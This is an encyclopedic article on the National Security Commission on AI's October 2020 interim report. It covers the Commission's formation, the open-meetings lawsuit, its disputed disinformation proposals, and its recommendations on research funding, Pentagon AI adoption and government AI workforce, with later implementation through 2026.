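# The National Security Commission on AI's Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations (October 2020)

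## How the report came about and what it argued

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body that advised the US President and Congress from 2018 to 2021 on what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for the country's defense and security. It had 15 members and no power to carry out its proposals. In October 2020 it published its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, which has more than 260 pages and makes 66 recommendations. They cover research funding, the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, the training and hiring of technical staff, computer chips and other technologies, and work with allies. The document was the Commission's third set of proposals that year and the second interim report that Congress required. The final report followed in March 2021.

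### The Commission and its calendar

Congress created the Commission in August 2018 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described its terms in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a case about what kind of body it was. The Secretary of Defense appointed two members and the Secretary of Commerce appointed one. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees appointed the other 12. Congress funded the Commission with $10 million from the Department of Defense (DoD) budget, although it was not part of the department. The Commission was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year and set new deadlines of December 2020 for an interim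 report and March 2021 for the final one.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chairman. Four others held senior posts at companies that sell computing services and software: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore at Google Cloud and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Christopher Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist. Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, William Mark, José-Marie Griffiths and Jason Matheny came from laboratories, research institutes and universities. Mignon Clyburn had been a communications regulator, and Katharina McFarland had been the Pentagon's assistant secretary for acquisition. The commissioners kept their ordinary jobs and met as a full group about every other month.

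The Commission decided to publish proposals every quarter, as its members became confident in them, rather than hold them all for its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that AI was moving too fast to wait, and that Congress would settle the next year's programs and budgets before a final report could reach it.

The Commission's main target was the NDAA. Most bills die, but Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members use it to carry many smaller proposals. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a bill, each chamber amends and passes its own version, and negotiators merge the two into one text for the President to sign, usually in December. The NDAA only authorizes programs. The money comes from separate appropriations bills, so an authorized program can still have no funding. To address both steps, the Commission attached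 draft legislative text and a funding chart to the October report. Schmidt told Breaking Defense that the report was timed to influence that year's NDAA and to give both presidential campaigns the proposals before the November election.

Two memos came before the October report. In March 2020 the Commission asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defense AI research to $2 billion, and to try out a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers. It also wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's central AI office, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, in July, added 35 proposals, including a classified technology plan to accompany the National Defense Strategy, a part-time digital reserve corps, a digital service academy, and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced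 chips. The July memo also contained the "Key Considerations", recommended practices for building and using AI responsibly.

### The lawsuit over open meetings

The commissioners made their decisions in the first year in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, asked for the Commission's records and for access to its meetings, got neither, and sued in September 2019. By then the Commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public.

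McFadden ruled for EPIC twice. On December 3, 2019, he held that the Commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. He relied on the wording of the law and rejected the government's argument that a body which only gives advice falls outside the act. Congress had placed the Commission "in the executive branch" as an independent establishment, and the act covers any "establishment in the executive branch". In the same NDAA, Congress had also set up a commission on cyberspace and expressly exempted it from the act, but had not exempted the AI commission.

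On June 1, 2020, McFadden held in the second ruling in the case (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) that the Federal Advisory Committee Act also applied. The law requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. It exempts committees made up entirely of permanent federal employees, full-time or part-time, and the government argued that the commissioners qualified. McFadden disagreed because people who work occasionally for a temporary body are neither permanent nor part-time in the legal sense. The first public meeting took place on July 20, and the members unanimously approved all 35 second-quarter proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The two sides settled the case a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence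 Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

### The October vote

The commissioners met online on the afternoon of October 8, 2020. Following the agenda in the Federal Register (2020), the heads of the working groups presented their drafts and the full Commission voted on what would go into the report. Most of it passed, but at the end the commissioners disagreed about a special project on disinformation made or spread with the help of AI. This was their only open disagreement of the autumn, and without the second ruling it would probably have taken place in private.

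The staff wanted the United States to "adopt an offensive approach" to foreign disinformation campaigns. They proposed a Malign Information Detection and Analysis Center, where intelligence analysts would trace false material and attribute it to the foreign governments behind it. Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020) reported the commissioners' responses. Schmidt backed everything in the draft but thought it was "probably still not enough", since fake video and text would only get better. Horvitz called the problem one of the key issues of the time. Moore doubted that the Commission knew how to attack it, because nobody could prepare for the next harmful uses. McFarland objected that no one had clearly defined "malign AI", and wanted a description of the threat before a plan to fight it. The commissioners took the subject out of the report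 and agreed to return to it the following quarter.

This decision largely explains why press accounts of the report give three different totals. Edwards (2020), in *AI National Security Commission Presents 80 Recommendations in Interim Report*, counted all 80 proposals in the draft, including those on disinformation. MeriTalk reported that the Commission had approved 71. The published report has 66. According to Defense Daily, the members put off 14 proposals, nine on disinformation and five on AI in the early years of school. Subtracting the nine from 80 leaves 71, and subtracting the other five leaves 66. No account of the meeting gives this calculation, but it fits all three figures.

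The 66 that survived went to the President and Congress on October 13, in five thematic chapters that the Commission called Tabs:

| Tab | Subject | Recommendations | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research | 8 | Awards, test facilities and data sets for researchers; more military research by industry |
| 2 | Defense and intelligence | 7 | Stronger chief technology officers, with funds of their own |
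| 3 | Talent | 28 | 21 on the government's workforce, 7 on education and retraining |
| 4 | Technology advantages | 12 | 4 on biotechnology, 3 on quantum computing, 4 on chips and supply chains, 1 on a White House technology council |
| 5 | International cooperation | 11 | NATO, the Indo-Pacific, technical standards, India and the European Union |

The number of recommendations in each area is a poor guide to its importance. Talent makes up more than two fifths of the list partly because the Commission counted small items separately, such as $5 million for an Army training program. The White House council is a single recommendation, but Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* singled it out as one of the most significant.

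### The argument of the co-chairs' letter

Schmidt and Work opened the report with a two-page letter. Defense against disinformation still stands first among its eight key ideas, though the nine proposals on the subject had gone. The reasoning that holds the 66 recommendations together comes down to four steps:

1. AI speeds up innovation in every field of science and engineering.
2. Leadership in AI depends on computing, data and talent.
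3. Leadership in AI becomes economic and military power.
4. Only action from the top of government will secure that leadership for the United States.

To support their claim about innovation, the co-chairs cited a few demonstrations. A program had written prose that could pass for a person's, an AI pilot had beaten an experienced human in a simulated dogfight, and an AI-powered command system had shot down a cruise missile in a test. None of these measures how much faster a laboratory works with AI. There is also a historical reason for caution about speed. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that general-purpose technologies, meaning those which many industries can use, affect growth through "a slow process of diffusion across the economy". But the co-chairs' program does not depend on AI being fast, since retraining a workforce or building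 a chip plant takes years under any forecast. In July the Commission had itself described the reform of the national security departments as "the work of a generation" that had to begin at once. A slower forecast would, however, weaken the case for carrying out all 66 recommendations together.

A lead in computing, data and talent may not last, because a rival can acquire all three. In a footnote to the October report, the Commission repeated its 2019 finding that China's spending on research and development had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015 and would probably pass America's within ten years. The co-chairs did not explain why a lead that others can pay to close should decide what they called "a much larger game". But the three are not equally easy to buy. In July the Commission had already identified hardware as the part of AI most worth putting under export controls, and it wanted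 the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. The co-chairs' premise therefore looks stronger for computing, where governments can slow a rival down, than for data or talent.

The claim that leadership leads to power has drawn the most developed criticism. Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (reviewed for the International Monetary Fund by Wellisz, 2024, in *Tomorrow's Electricity*) that nations rise far more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many sectors than by dominating a few new industries. An essay in China Leadership Monitor applies the idea to China and finds an "AI implementation gap" between the country's new advances and their use across its economy. If that is right, ranking countries by their breakthroughs will overrate China.

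The Commission makes a similar point in Tab 2. Citing the Pentagon's 2018 strategy, it writes that the advantage now goes to the militaries that best integrate a new technology and adapt their way of fighting to it, rather than to whoever develops it first. Its examples come from the 1920s and 1930s, when every major military had access to aircraft, radio and radar, but it was the Germans who used them to develop Blitzkrieg, the US Navy carrier warfare, and the British an integrated air defense.

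In written testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) limited the scope of the objection, saying that his findings concern economic growth and have "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. A new method of breaking codes, for instance, may benefit whoever has it first, even if few businesses ever adopt it. Most of the Commission's recommendations for defense, intelligence and the government workforce are also about getting AI into use. The criticism therefore applies more to the letter's talk of winning than to the proposals behind it.

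Work told reporters that the country was in an "innovation competition" with China unlike any it had faced before. Governments that believe they are in a race have a reason to field systems before testing them properly, and to see a rival's caution as an opening. The Commission answered this concern with a principle it had adopted in 2019, that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible. In October it urged the State and Defense Departments to press NATO members for common documentation and for systems that hold up under attack. These measures address the danger of careless systems on the American side but do little about the rivalry. Only one of the 66 recommendations, on monitoring disease outbreaks, proposes working with all nations.

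The Commission also argued that leadership must come from the top. Schmidt said he had learned that "it really matters how high you are in the organization", and the letter calls for a White House technology council and a presidential adviser. The commissioners' own interests are hardest to ignore here, because executives of four large technology companies were helping to advise the government to spend more on AI and to give technology more weight in its decisions. The Commission also wanted the adviser to have "strong ties to the private sector technology community", a phrase Defense One quoted alongside complaints about revolving doors between Silicon Valley and the last two administrations. Records that EPIC obtained through its lawsuit show that Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

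Such an interest is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it. Much of the expertise in AI was in these companies, and awards for academic researchers or grants for small firms do not obviously favor Oracle or Amazon. The report's best evidence is the case of William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in the late 1970s. He ranked third in the department, met the Secretary of Defense every day, and used that position to drive the development of stealth aircraft and precision weapons. His case shows that rank can help, but it is one favorable example, and overseeing a single department's research and purchasing is a much narrower job than coordinating the whole government, as the council would have to do.

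Some of the Commission's proposals were already in the House and Senate drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. Congress enacted the bill on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. The commissioners approved their final report on March 1, 2021, and the Commission closed that October, when its mandate expired.

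## Research funding and the adoption of AI by the Pentagon and intelligence agencies

Tabs 1 and 2 of the October report address two weaknesses in how the US government pays for new technology. Short grants for defined projects discourage researchers from taking risks, and promising military prototypes are often abandoned before anyone buys them. The 15 recommendations range from awards for individual scientists to a chief technology officer for the intelligence agencies.

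### Awards for people rather than projects

An ordinary federal research grant pays for a specific project with an expected outcome. This favors safe work, since reviewers can judge a modest extension of known results more easily than an idea that may fail. NSCAI's proposed AI Innovator Award would instead fund a person. Applicants would describe a general program of research, with the understanding that they might change direction.

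Winners would receive about $5.5 million each over five years to cover their salary, staff and equipment, and would have to spend 75 percent of their time on research. By comparison, the National Science Foundation's (NSF) main award for promising young faculty pays about $500,000 over the same period. A nonprofit overseen by NSF would run the program. Each year a small, rotating panel of AI experts would choose 10 to 20 people at any stage of their careers, and it would give them feedback throughout the award. The Commission estimated that the program, with at most 100 researchers at a time, would cost about $125 million a year, plus extra for major equipment. Winners could apply for a second term, but 20 new winners a year would fill all 100 places within five years and leave no room for renewals.

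The panel would rank candidates by the highest score that any reviewer gave them, not by their average. Three invented candidates, each with scores out of ten from three reviewers, show the difference:

| Candidate | Scores | Average | Rank by average | Highest score | Rank by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 10, 6, 3 | 6.3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 8, 7, 5 | 6.7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

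Averaging favors candidate A, whom every reviewer finds acceptable but none finds exceptional. The Commission's method favors B, because one reviewer sees exceptional promise and the other two reviewers' doubts no longer count. This suits a program seeking a few large successes, but it also lets one mistaken or biased reviewer put someone at the top of the list.

The Commission's main evidence came from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that funds biomedical researchers in a similar way. In 2011 the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes investigators published high-impact papers at a significantly higher rate and took up novel topics more often. But the institute had chosen them for their promise, and matching scientists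 on past achievements may not fully account for that. The investigators also had longer funding and better feedback, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The study covered the life sciences, and an AI researcher may need far more computing power than the award would buy. A 2019 evaluation of the National Institutes of Health's own high-risk awards also found them unusually productive, so support for the idea does not depend on one study. The Commission wanted Congress to require an assessment after seven years to find out whether the idea worked in AI.

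### Shared resources for researchers

Four other proposals would support groups of researchers or supply things that a single laboratory cannot easily build:

| Proposal | What it would provide | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Team awards | Five years of funding for 5 to 10 new multidisciplinary teams a year | $50 million a year, rising to $250 million |
| Testbeds | 5 to 10 new or modernized sites for trying out AI, such as a self-driving test range or an instrumented home | No total given |
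| Data sets | Complex scientific data that the Department of Energy would clean, host and update | $25 million a year for five years |
| Research challenge | A contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research | $75 million for about ten teams over five years |

The Commission supported the team awards by citing studies which found that research combining different kinds of knowledge is more likely to produce breakthroughs, but that scientifically diverse teams are less likely to win grants. Each team would get $4 million to $10 million a year. Adding five teams a year at $10 million each would bring annual spending to the $250 million ceiling after five years, while adding ten a year would limit the average award to $5 million. The budget would therefore require keeping either the number of teams or the size of the awards near the low end of its range. At full size, the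 innovator and team awards together would cost $375 million a year, a quarter of the $1.5 billion that the administration had requested for AI research across the agencies for fiscal year 2021.

The DARPA contest would follow the agency's 2004 Grand Challenge, which sped up the development of driverless vehicles. The Commission suggested disaster response as an example of the right scale. Teams would combine satellite and aerial images from the first 24 hours after a hurricane into a single picture for rescuers, and judges would score some of the work against data from earlier storms. The Commission also wanted funding arranged in advance for whatever the contest produced. It is unclear what became of the contest, the data program and the two award schemes.

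In March 2020, the Commission proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data. Its October proposals for testbeds and data sets would have added to this pool. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, Congress set up a task force to plan the resource, and NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers access to computing, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies.

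The Commission described a separate "digital ecosystem" for researchers inside the national security agencies. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy would keep their own data, trained models, software, testing services and computers, but list them in a common registry where authorized users elsewhere could find and use them. An agency could then share a trained model even when it could not share the secret data used to train it. In a footnote, the Commission warned that outsiders can partly reconstruct training data by querying a model, so sharing models would still depend on trust. Agencies would also have to accept one another's security approvals for software, because otherwise each shared tool would need a new review for every new user.

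The October report gives the principles of this ecosystem but does not specify a budget, timetable or responsible official. The Commission left implementation to its final report, which made such an ecosystem part of a plan for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025.

### The gap between the laboratory and the budget

The Pentagon divides its research money into separate categories. Laboratories receive funds for basic research, applied research and early technology development. Money for realistic prototypes usually goes to program offices, which buy and manage equipment for the armed services. These offices must request the money as part of a five-year plan, about two years before they can spend it.

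Defense officials use the term "valley of death" for the gap between the end of a research project and the arrival of money to adopt its results. If a laboratory finishes an unexpectedly good tool for sorting drone video in October 2021, a program manager who has not already set money aside may be unable to pay for it until October 2023. In the meantime, the research grant ends, the team takes other work, and the software falls behind the best commercial tools. The delay is worse for AI than for shipbuilding because a manager cannot predict in 2021 which AI methods will matter two years later.

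NSCAI wanted the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to have a fund for AI projects that did not yet have money from a program office. It would start as a pilot, with about $200 million in the fiscal year 2022 budget request. The Under Secretary would work with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Joint Staff and the services to pick projects, then pay for trials under realistic conditions while a program office requested its own money. The plan also required authority to transfer the funds to the services, which would run many of the trials. If the pilot worked, the Pentagon would set up similar funds for other technologies.

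The Rapid Innovation Fund was a precedent. Congress financed it from fiscal year 2011 to 2019, providing $175 million to $200 million in most of those years, then gave it nothing for 2020 and ordered a study of its effectiveness. The study found that more than half of the awards made from 2011 to 2016 had moved into military use or were expected to. That is encouraging for a program meant to take risks, but the figure combines results with forecasts and does not show how many projects would have found a buyer without the fund. The fund covered every kind of technology, whereas the Commission was asking for about as much money for AI alone.

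Once the trial ended, a service would still have to include the project in its budget, and the Under Secretary could not force it to. William Perry, the Commission's model for the post, had considerable authority over purchasing as well as research. In 2016, Congress divided these responsibilities by creating one under secretary for research and another for acquisition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reports a concern that this split would make the valley of death worse. The Commission did not propose to reverse the split, so its fund would have restored only part of Perry's influence.

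Congress and the Pentagon have since tried other ways to move new technology into use. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022 authorized a pilot program, APFIT, to speed the purchase of innovative technologies, and Congress gave it $100 million in its first year. The Under Secretary's office manages the program, but it is open to all technologies. It pays for early production, so it helps at a later stage than the Commission's fund, when a product is ready to buy.

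The Joint Acceleration Reserve, a newer scheme, begins with the fiscal year 2027 budget. Under the Office of the Secretary of War's memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), budget officials set aside part of the department's planned spending each year. A board led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then recommends which urgent military problems and tested solutions to fund. Slides from MHSRS, a military health research symposium, present the reserve as a way around delays in the services' own budget plans.

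The reserve has the same purpose as the Commission's fund, but it is not limited to AI, and the Under Secretary can recommend projects for it but does not control the money. Most importantly, officials distribute it during the regular budget review, and the money reaches the services through the department's annual request to Congress. The reserve therefore makes it easier for a good prototype to win a place in the next budget, but it does not provide money for the months before that budget takes effect, the gap the Commission's fund was meant to cover.

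### Getting more from private companies

The Commission thought the Pentagon treated companies mainly as sellers of finished goods and neglected them as research partners. It compared an estimate that five large technology companies spent $80.5 billion on AI research in 2018 with about $4 billion in unclassified defense spending on AI in 2020. The comparison is misleading because $80.5 billion is roughly what the five companies spent on all research, including work on warehouses and phones. Even so, much of the AI talent was clearly in industry.

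As one remedy, the Commission wanted officials to tell companies what the military needed by regularly publishing technical objectives. The Under Secretary had named 11 priorities, but categories such as "microelectronics" were too broad to give investors much guidance. The Commission wanted objectives as specific as stacking chips in three dimensions. Officials would have to give companies enough detail to guide their work without revealing American military weaknesses to adversaries.

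Another was to reform the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which the Pentagon awards about $1.8 billion a year. It works in three phases:

1. A six-month award of about $50,000 to $250,000 tests whether an idea is feasible.
2. A two-year award of about $750,000 to $1.7 million develops a prototype.
3. The company brings the product to market or into military use, without further money from the program.

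In 2018 the Pentagon's small-business program made 1,106 first-phase awards and 820 second-phase awards. These went to different groups of companies, but the totals suggest that the steepest drop comes later, when the program's money runs out. The Commission therefore asked for larger follow-on awards to successful prototypes, earlier contact with military users, and simpler contracts. It also wanted to let agencies require matching private investment from the second phase onward. The Air Force already offered awards of up to $15 million on a related model, in which private investors could match the combined contribution of the small-business program and a military buyer.

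Private money is a useful sign that a company can survive, and requiring it would help screen out "SBIR mills", firms that live on repeated research awards without producing anything the military uses. But investors prefer products that also have a civilian market, so a strict matching rule could exclude a tool that only the military needs. The Commission partly recognized this problem, saying that matching should not replace the government's own assessment of a company. It also relayed Pentagon officials' warning that if every first-phase project succeeded, the program would probably not be taking enough risk. A 2022 law raised the standards for firms that win many awards and required agencies to vet applicants, although the vetting mainly concerns foreign ties.

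For longer projects, the Commission proposed an AI Catalyst Initiative costing a total of $100 million to $250 million over five to seven years. Teams of two or more companies would work with soldiers, sailors or other users on a broad problem and produce several prototypes, much as a company does with a new product line. DARPA or the services' innovation offices would run the teams under existing contract rules. One of these rules lets the Pentagon keep a finished but unfunded prototype available for up to three years, which would reduce the effect of the budget gap. The Commission conceded that rival companies might not want to share a team.

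The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 contains a Catalyst Pathfinder Program, which links operational Army units with research partners. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* does not connect the program with the Commission. Its name and its pairing of researchers with users resemble the Commission's proposal, but it is an Army program and is not specifically about AI.

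### A seat on the requirements council

Each military service buys most of its own equipment, and much of the resulting data is stored in proprietary formats that AI systems elsewhere cannot read, so money alone would not make the services' systems work together. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of senior officers from each service and chaired by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was supposed to guard against such incompatibility by checking whether proposed equipment met the needs of the whole force. General John Hyten, the Vice Chairman in 2020, called shared functions such as logistics and command "lost children" because no single service was responsible for them.

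The Commission recommended making the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering co-chair of the Council and its chief science advisor. The Under Secretary would write technical guidance for joint operations, check whether the services' requirements were feasible, and bring in forecasts of new technology. The Commission asked for $10 million to expand a small intelligence cell in the Under Secretary's office to supply those forecasts. The cell would track research worldwide and take in military staff for 3 to 12 months at a time. The Commission also wanted to restore the cell head's direct line to the Under Secretary.

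Congress adopted the advisory half of the Commission's proposal for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022 made the Under Secretary the Council's Chief Technical Advisor but left the Vice Chairman as sole chair. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Requirements Oversight Council* section, the advisor helps judge whether requirements are technically feasible and suggests new ones that emerging technology makes possible. These duties closely match what the Commission wanted. The Congressional Research Service describes the change and the independent study of the role that Congress ordered with it, but does not mention the Commission.

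On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to the process through which the Council approved requirements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, this returned the job of setting requirements to the services after 22 years. Each year, the Council now ranks the most important problems facing the joint force. Congress wrote a similar change into law that December to remove "bureaucratic validation of service requirements", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*.

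The U.S. Code still names the Under Secretary as the Council's Chief Technical Advisor, but co-chairing the Council would now bring less power over what the services buy. The more influential seats are on the new board that recommends how to spend the Joint Acceleration Reserve, which the Under Secretary does not co-chair either. The Office of the Secretary of War instead put the Under Secretary in charge of a new office that works with industry on the Council's top problems and organizes experiments to test solutions. By June 2026, the U.S. Code also listed field experiments with prototypes among the Under Secretary's duties. The Commission had hoped to bring technologists and military users together, and these changes do so more through experiments than through a vote on requirements.

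The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has also risen in rank. In 2020 the Pentagon's third-ranking civilian was the Chief Management Officer, whose job was to cut costs. Congress abolished that position in January 2021, and by the end of the year the Under Secretary ranked third, as Perry had when he held the post.

The Commission wanted the JAIC's director to report to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary and concentrate on delivering AI quickly, while the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering focused on the longer term. Congress moved the center under the Deputy Secretary in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with its data and digital service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 Feinberg placed that office under the Under Secretary. This reversed the reporting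 line the Commission had asked for, but it strengthened the official the Commission most wanted to strengthen.

### A technology chief for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies collect more than their staff can look at. In 2017 the US command for the Middle East needed over 2,800 hours of video a day. The Commission calculated that watching it all once would take 280 people ten hours each. Software that picks out the important frames would leave analysts time for analysis, but agencies that label and store data differently cannot easily share such tools.

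The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, already had a Director of Science and Technology, but the law did not give this official power comparable to the Pentagon Under Secretary's to set research policy and supervise it. NSCAI proposed making this official the chief technology officer for all the agencies, reporting directly to the Director of National Intelligence, with a fund for AI projects about to run out of research money. The officer would write a technology plan to accompany the National Intelligence Strategy. Common standards would follow for labeling data, moving it between levels of secrecy, approving software and documenting AI systems.

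If an agency ignored the standards, the chief technology officer could stop it from spending its AI research money until it complied. This would give agencies a strong incentive to comply, but it would also delay work that the Commission wanted to speed up, and an agency that was slow to adopt AI might not mind losing the money much. Many of the agencies also belong to the Department of Defense, so a suspension could set the intelligence director against the Secretary of Defense. The Commission asked for coordination with the Pentagon on standards but did not explain who would prevail in such a dispute.

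The last recommendation concerned open sources, which are public materials such as news, company reports, academic papers and commercial satellite images. The Commission quoted political scientist Amy Zegart and former CIA deputy director Michael Morell, who argued that open-source work would never get enough attention inside an agency devoted to secrets and needed its own agency. The Commission proposed a milder change, in which each agency would keep its own analysts while the director's office bought data for common use, set privacy rules and found unclassified work for people awaiting security clearances. This would avoid the cost of a new bureaucracy but leave open-source work competing with secret intelligence for money and prestige in every agency. It is unclear whether the Director of Science and Technology ever received the proposed powers, including the power to suspend spending.

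## Recruiting and training people who can use AI

The technology chiefs and funds proposed in Tab 2 would need staff who could build, buy and use AI, and the government had too few. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) told Congress in September that talent was "the critical variable" in competition with other powers. The House draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 already included 11 provisions from the Commission's first memo, most of them on the AI workforce, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). Tab 3 of the October report added 28 recommendations.

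### The missing career

In more than 100 interviews, NSCAI's staff kept hearing that people skilled in software, data science or AI could not spend a government career using those skills. Civilians had no such career path outside research and development. The armed forces let doctors and lawyers practice their professions throughout their service, but moved programmers from post to post and eventually into management. The Commission called the lack of these career paths "arguably the single most important issue impeding government modernization".

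It divided the people who needed AI skills into five groups:

| Group | Work | What the group lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Prepare data; build, test and maintain AI | Careers that keep their skills in practice |
| Organizational leaders | Set goals and budgets | A realistic idea of what AI can do and the data it needs |
| Junior leaders | Supervise the people who use AI | Enough knowledge to judge when to trust a system's output |
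| Policy experts, such as diplomats | Shape policy and negotiate | Enough technical knowledge to argue beyond the basics |
| Acquisition professionals | Buy and maintain systems | Familiarity with software, and up-to-date training |

### A job category for civilians

The US civil service sorts jobs into occupational series, formal categories that agencies use to recruit, track and promote people. Creating one normally takes three steps:

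1. An agency's head of personnel asks the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service rules, for a new series. The request must give the number of jobs affected, their duties and the reasons why existing categories do not work.
2. OPM decides whether the agency has made its case.
3. OPM drafts the new category with experts from the agencies, takes comments for 60 days and publishes a final version.

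This can take as little as six months, but the first step, documenting a staff shortage, is difficult for AI work. Personnel offices measure a shortage by comparing the staff they have with the staff a known task requires. An agency that has never used AI to sort satellite images does not know how many specialists it would need, so it cannot document a shortage. Without the right job category, it also struggles to hire people who could work out the number.

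The Commission wanted OPM to skip to the third step without waiting for a request. Its draft law would have given OPM 270 days to create series for software development, software engineering, data science and knowledge management, and a separate one for AI. The AI series would cover jobs ranging from machine learning engineer to ethicist. The Commission acknowledged that a new series doesn't create jobs by itself, because agency leaders still have to ask for them.

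OPM created a data science job series in December 2021. For AI, it instead issued guidance in 2024 on classifying the work within existing series. Agencies could therefore hire AI specialists without waiting for a new series, but those specialists remained spread across many job types, which makes them harder to count and manage as a group.

### Careers and training in the armed forces

The Commission proposed that each military service create career fields for software development, data science and AI. People could enter these fields when they joined the military or transfer in later, and could be promoted as specialists without becoming managers. Certificates would record narrower skills such as data engineering or AI safety, much as the Army records parachute training in a soldier's file. The Army created an AI and machine learning specialty for officers in December 2025.

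The Commission also wanted to reserve some posts, in planning and doctrine as well as technical work, for officers certified in emerging technology. Officers would earn points toward certification through courses, fellowships at technology companies and earlier technical jobs. The proposal was modeled on an existing rule that reserves certain posts for officers qualified to work across the services. Ambitious officers would have a reason to study that a voluntary course doesn't give them, because they would need the certification to get desirable posts.

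Generals, admirals and senior civilians would take a short course every two years. Twenty percent would have to pass in the first year, rising by ten percentage points a year to 80 percent in the seventh. Congress ordered executive education of this kind in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, and a separate law in October 2022 required AI training for federal officials who buy technology. Policy experts would also take short courses, although the Commission expected them to still struggle when debating genuine experts from other countries.

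Training for junior leaders would cover defining a problem, collecting data and interpreting probabilities. A soldier who uses face recognition to identify people, for instance, needs to know what the software's confidence score means. If the scores are accurate, about 30 of every 100 matches at 70 percent confidence are wrong, compared with 10 of every 100 at 90 percent.

The Army's own training program started far below the scale it needed. The Army planned to train 400,000 AI users in about ten years, or 40,000 a year. Enlisted technicians would spend a year at Carnegie Mellon University, then each train about 100 users a year, so the plan required about 400 technicians working at once. The first class, in 2020, had 12 technicians, who could train about 12,000 users in a decade, or 3 percent of the goal.

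Adding a class of 12 technicians every year would train only about 54,000 users in ten years, because each class spends its first year studying. Reaching 400,000 would take classes of about 89, even if nobody left. The Commission endorsed the program and asked for $5 million in fiscal year 2022 and $6 million a year after that, but did not address this shortfall. Spread over 40,000 users a year, $6 million is $150 each, and that money also had to cover master's degrees and courses for generals.

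### New ways into government

Under a scholarship for service, the government pays for a student's education in return for a set period of work. In its July memo, NSCAI found that the two main programs, CyberCorps and the Pentagon's SMART, together produced about 590 graduates a year. CyberCorps was limited to cybersecurity, and only about half of SMART's 2019 winners were studying digital subjects. In October, NSCAI asked for a separate AI program, modeled on CyberCorps and run by NSF and OPM.

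Congress authorized an AI scholarship-for-service program in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Senate's draft defense bill had included a similar proposal two years earlier, as Schmidt and colleagues noted in their testimony. It is unclear how many graduates the program has brought into government.

The Commission also backed a bill to create a STEM Corps for the Pentagon. Students would receive up to $40,000 a year and then work for the department for at least three years. The proposed budget of $5 million a year would pay for about 110 scholarships, so reaching the target of 500 depended on contributions from companies. In return, graduates could move to one of those companies after three years at the department. The Commission recognized that the Pentagon might lose people just as they became useful, but it thought the moves could also build ties with industry.

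Scholarship programs may not produce the particular specialists an agency needs when it needs them, so the Commission recommended recruiting offices of up to 20 people at the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Recruiters would visit campuses and conferences, offer bonuses and use existing powers to hire without the usual competition. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022 required the Pentagon to appoint a chief digital recruiting officer, in a provision that closely followed the Commission's draft.

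Another proposal would let civilian security agencies exchange staff with companies for three months to two years, extendable to a maximum of four. A company would keep paying any employee it sent to the government, and that employee could not work on matters involving the company. A government employee sent to a company would have to work for the government afterward for twice the length of the assignment.

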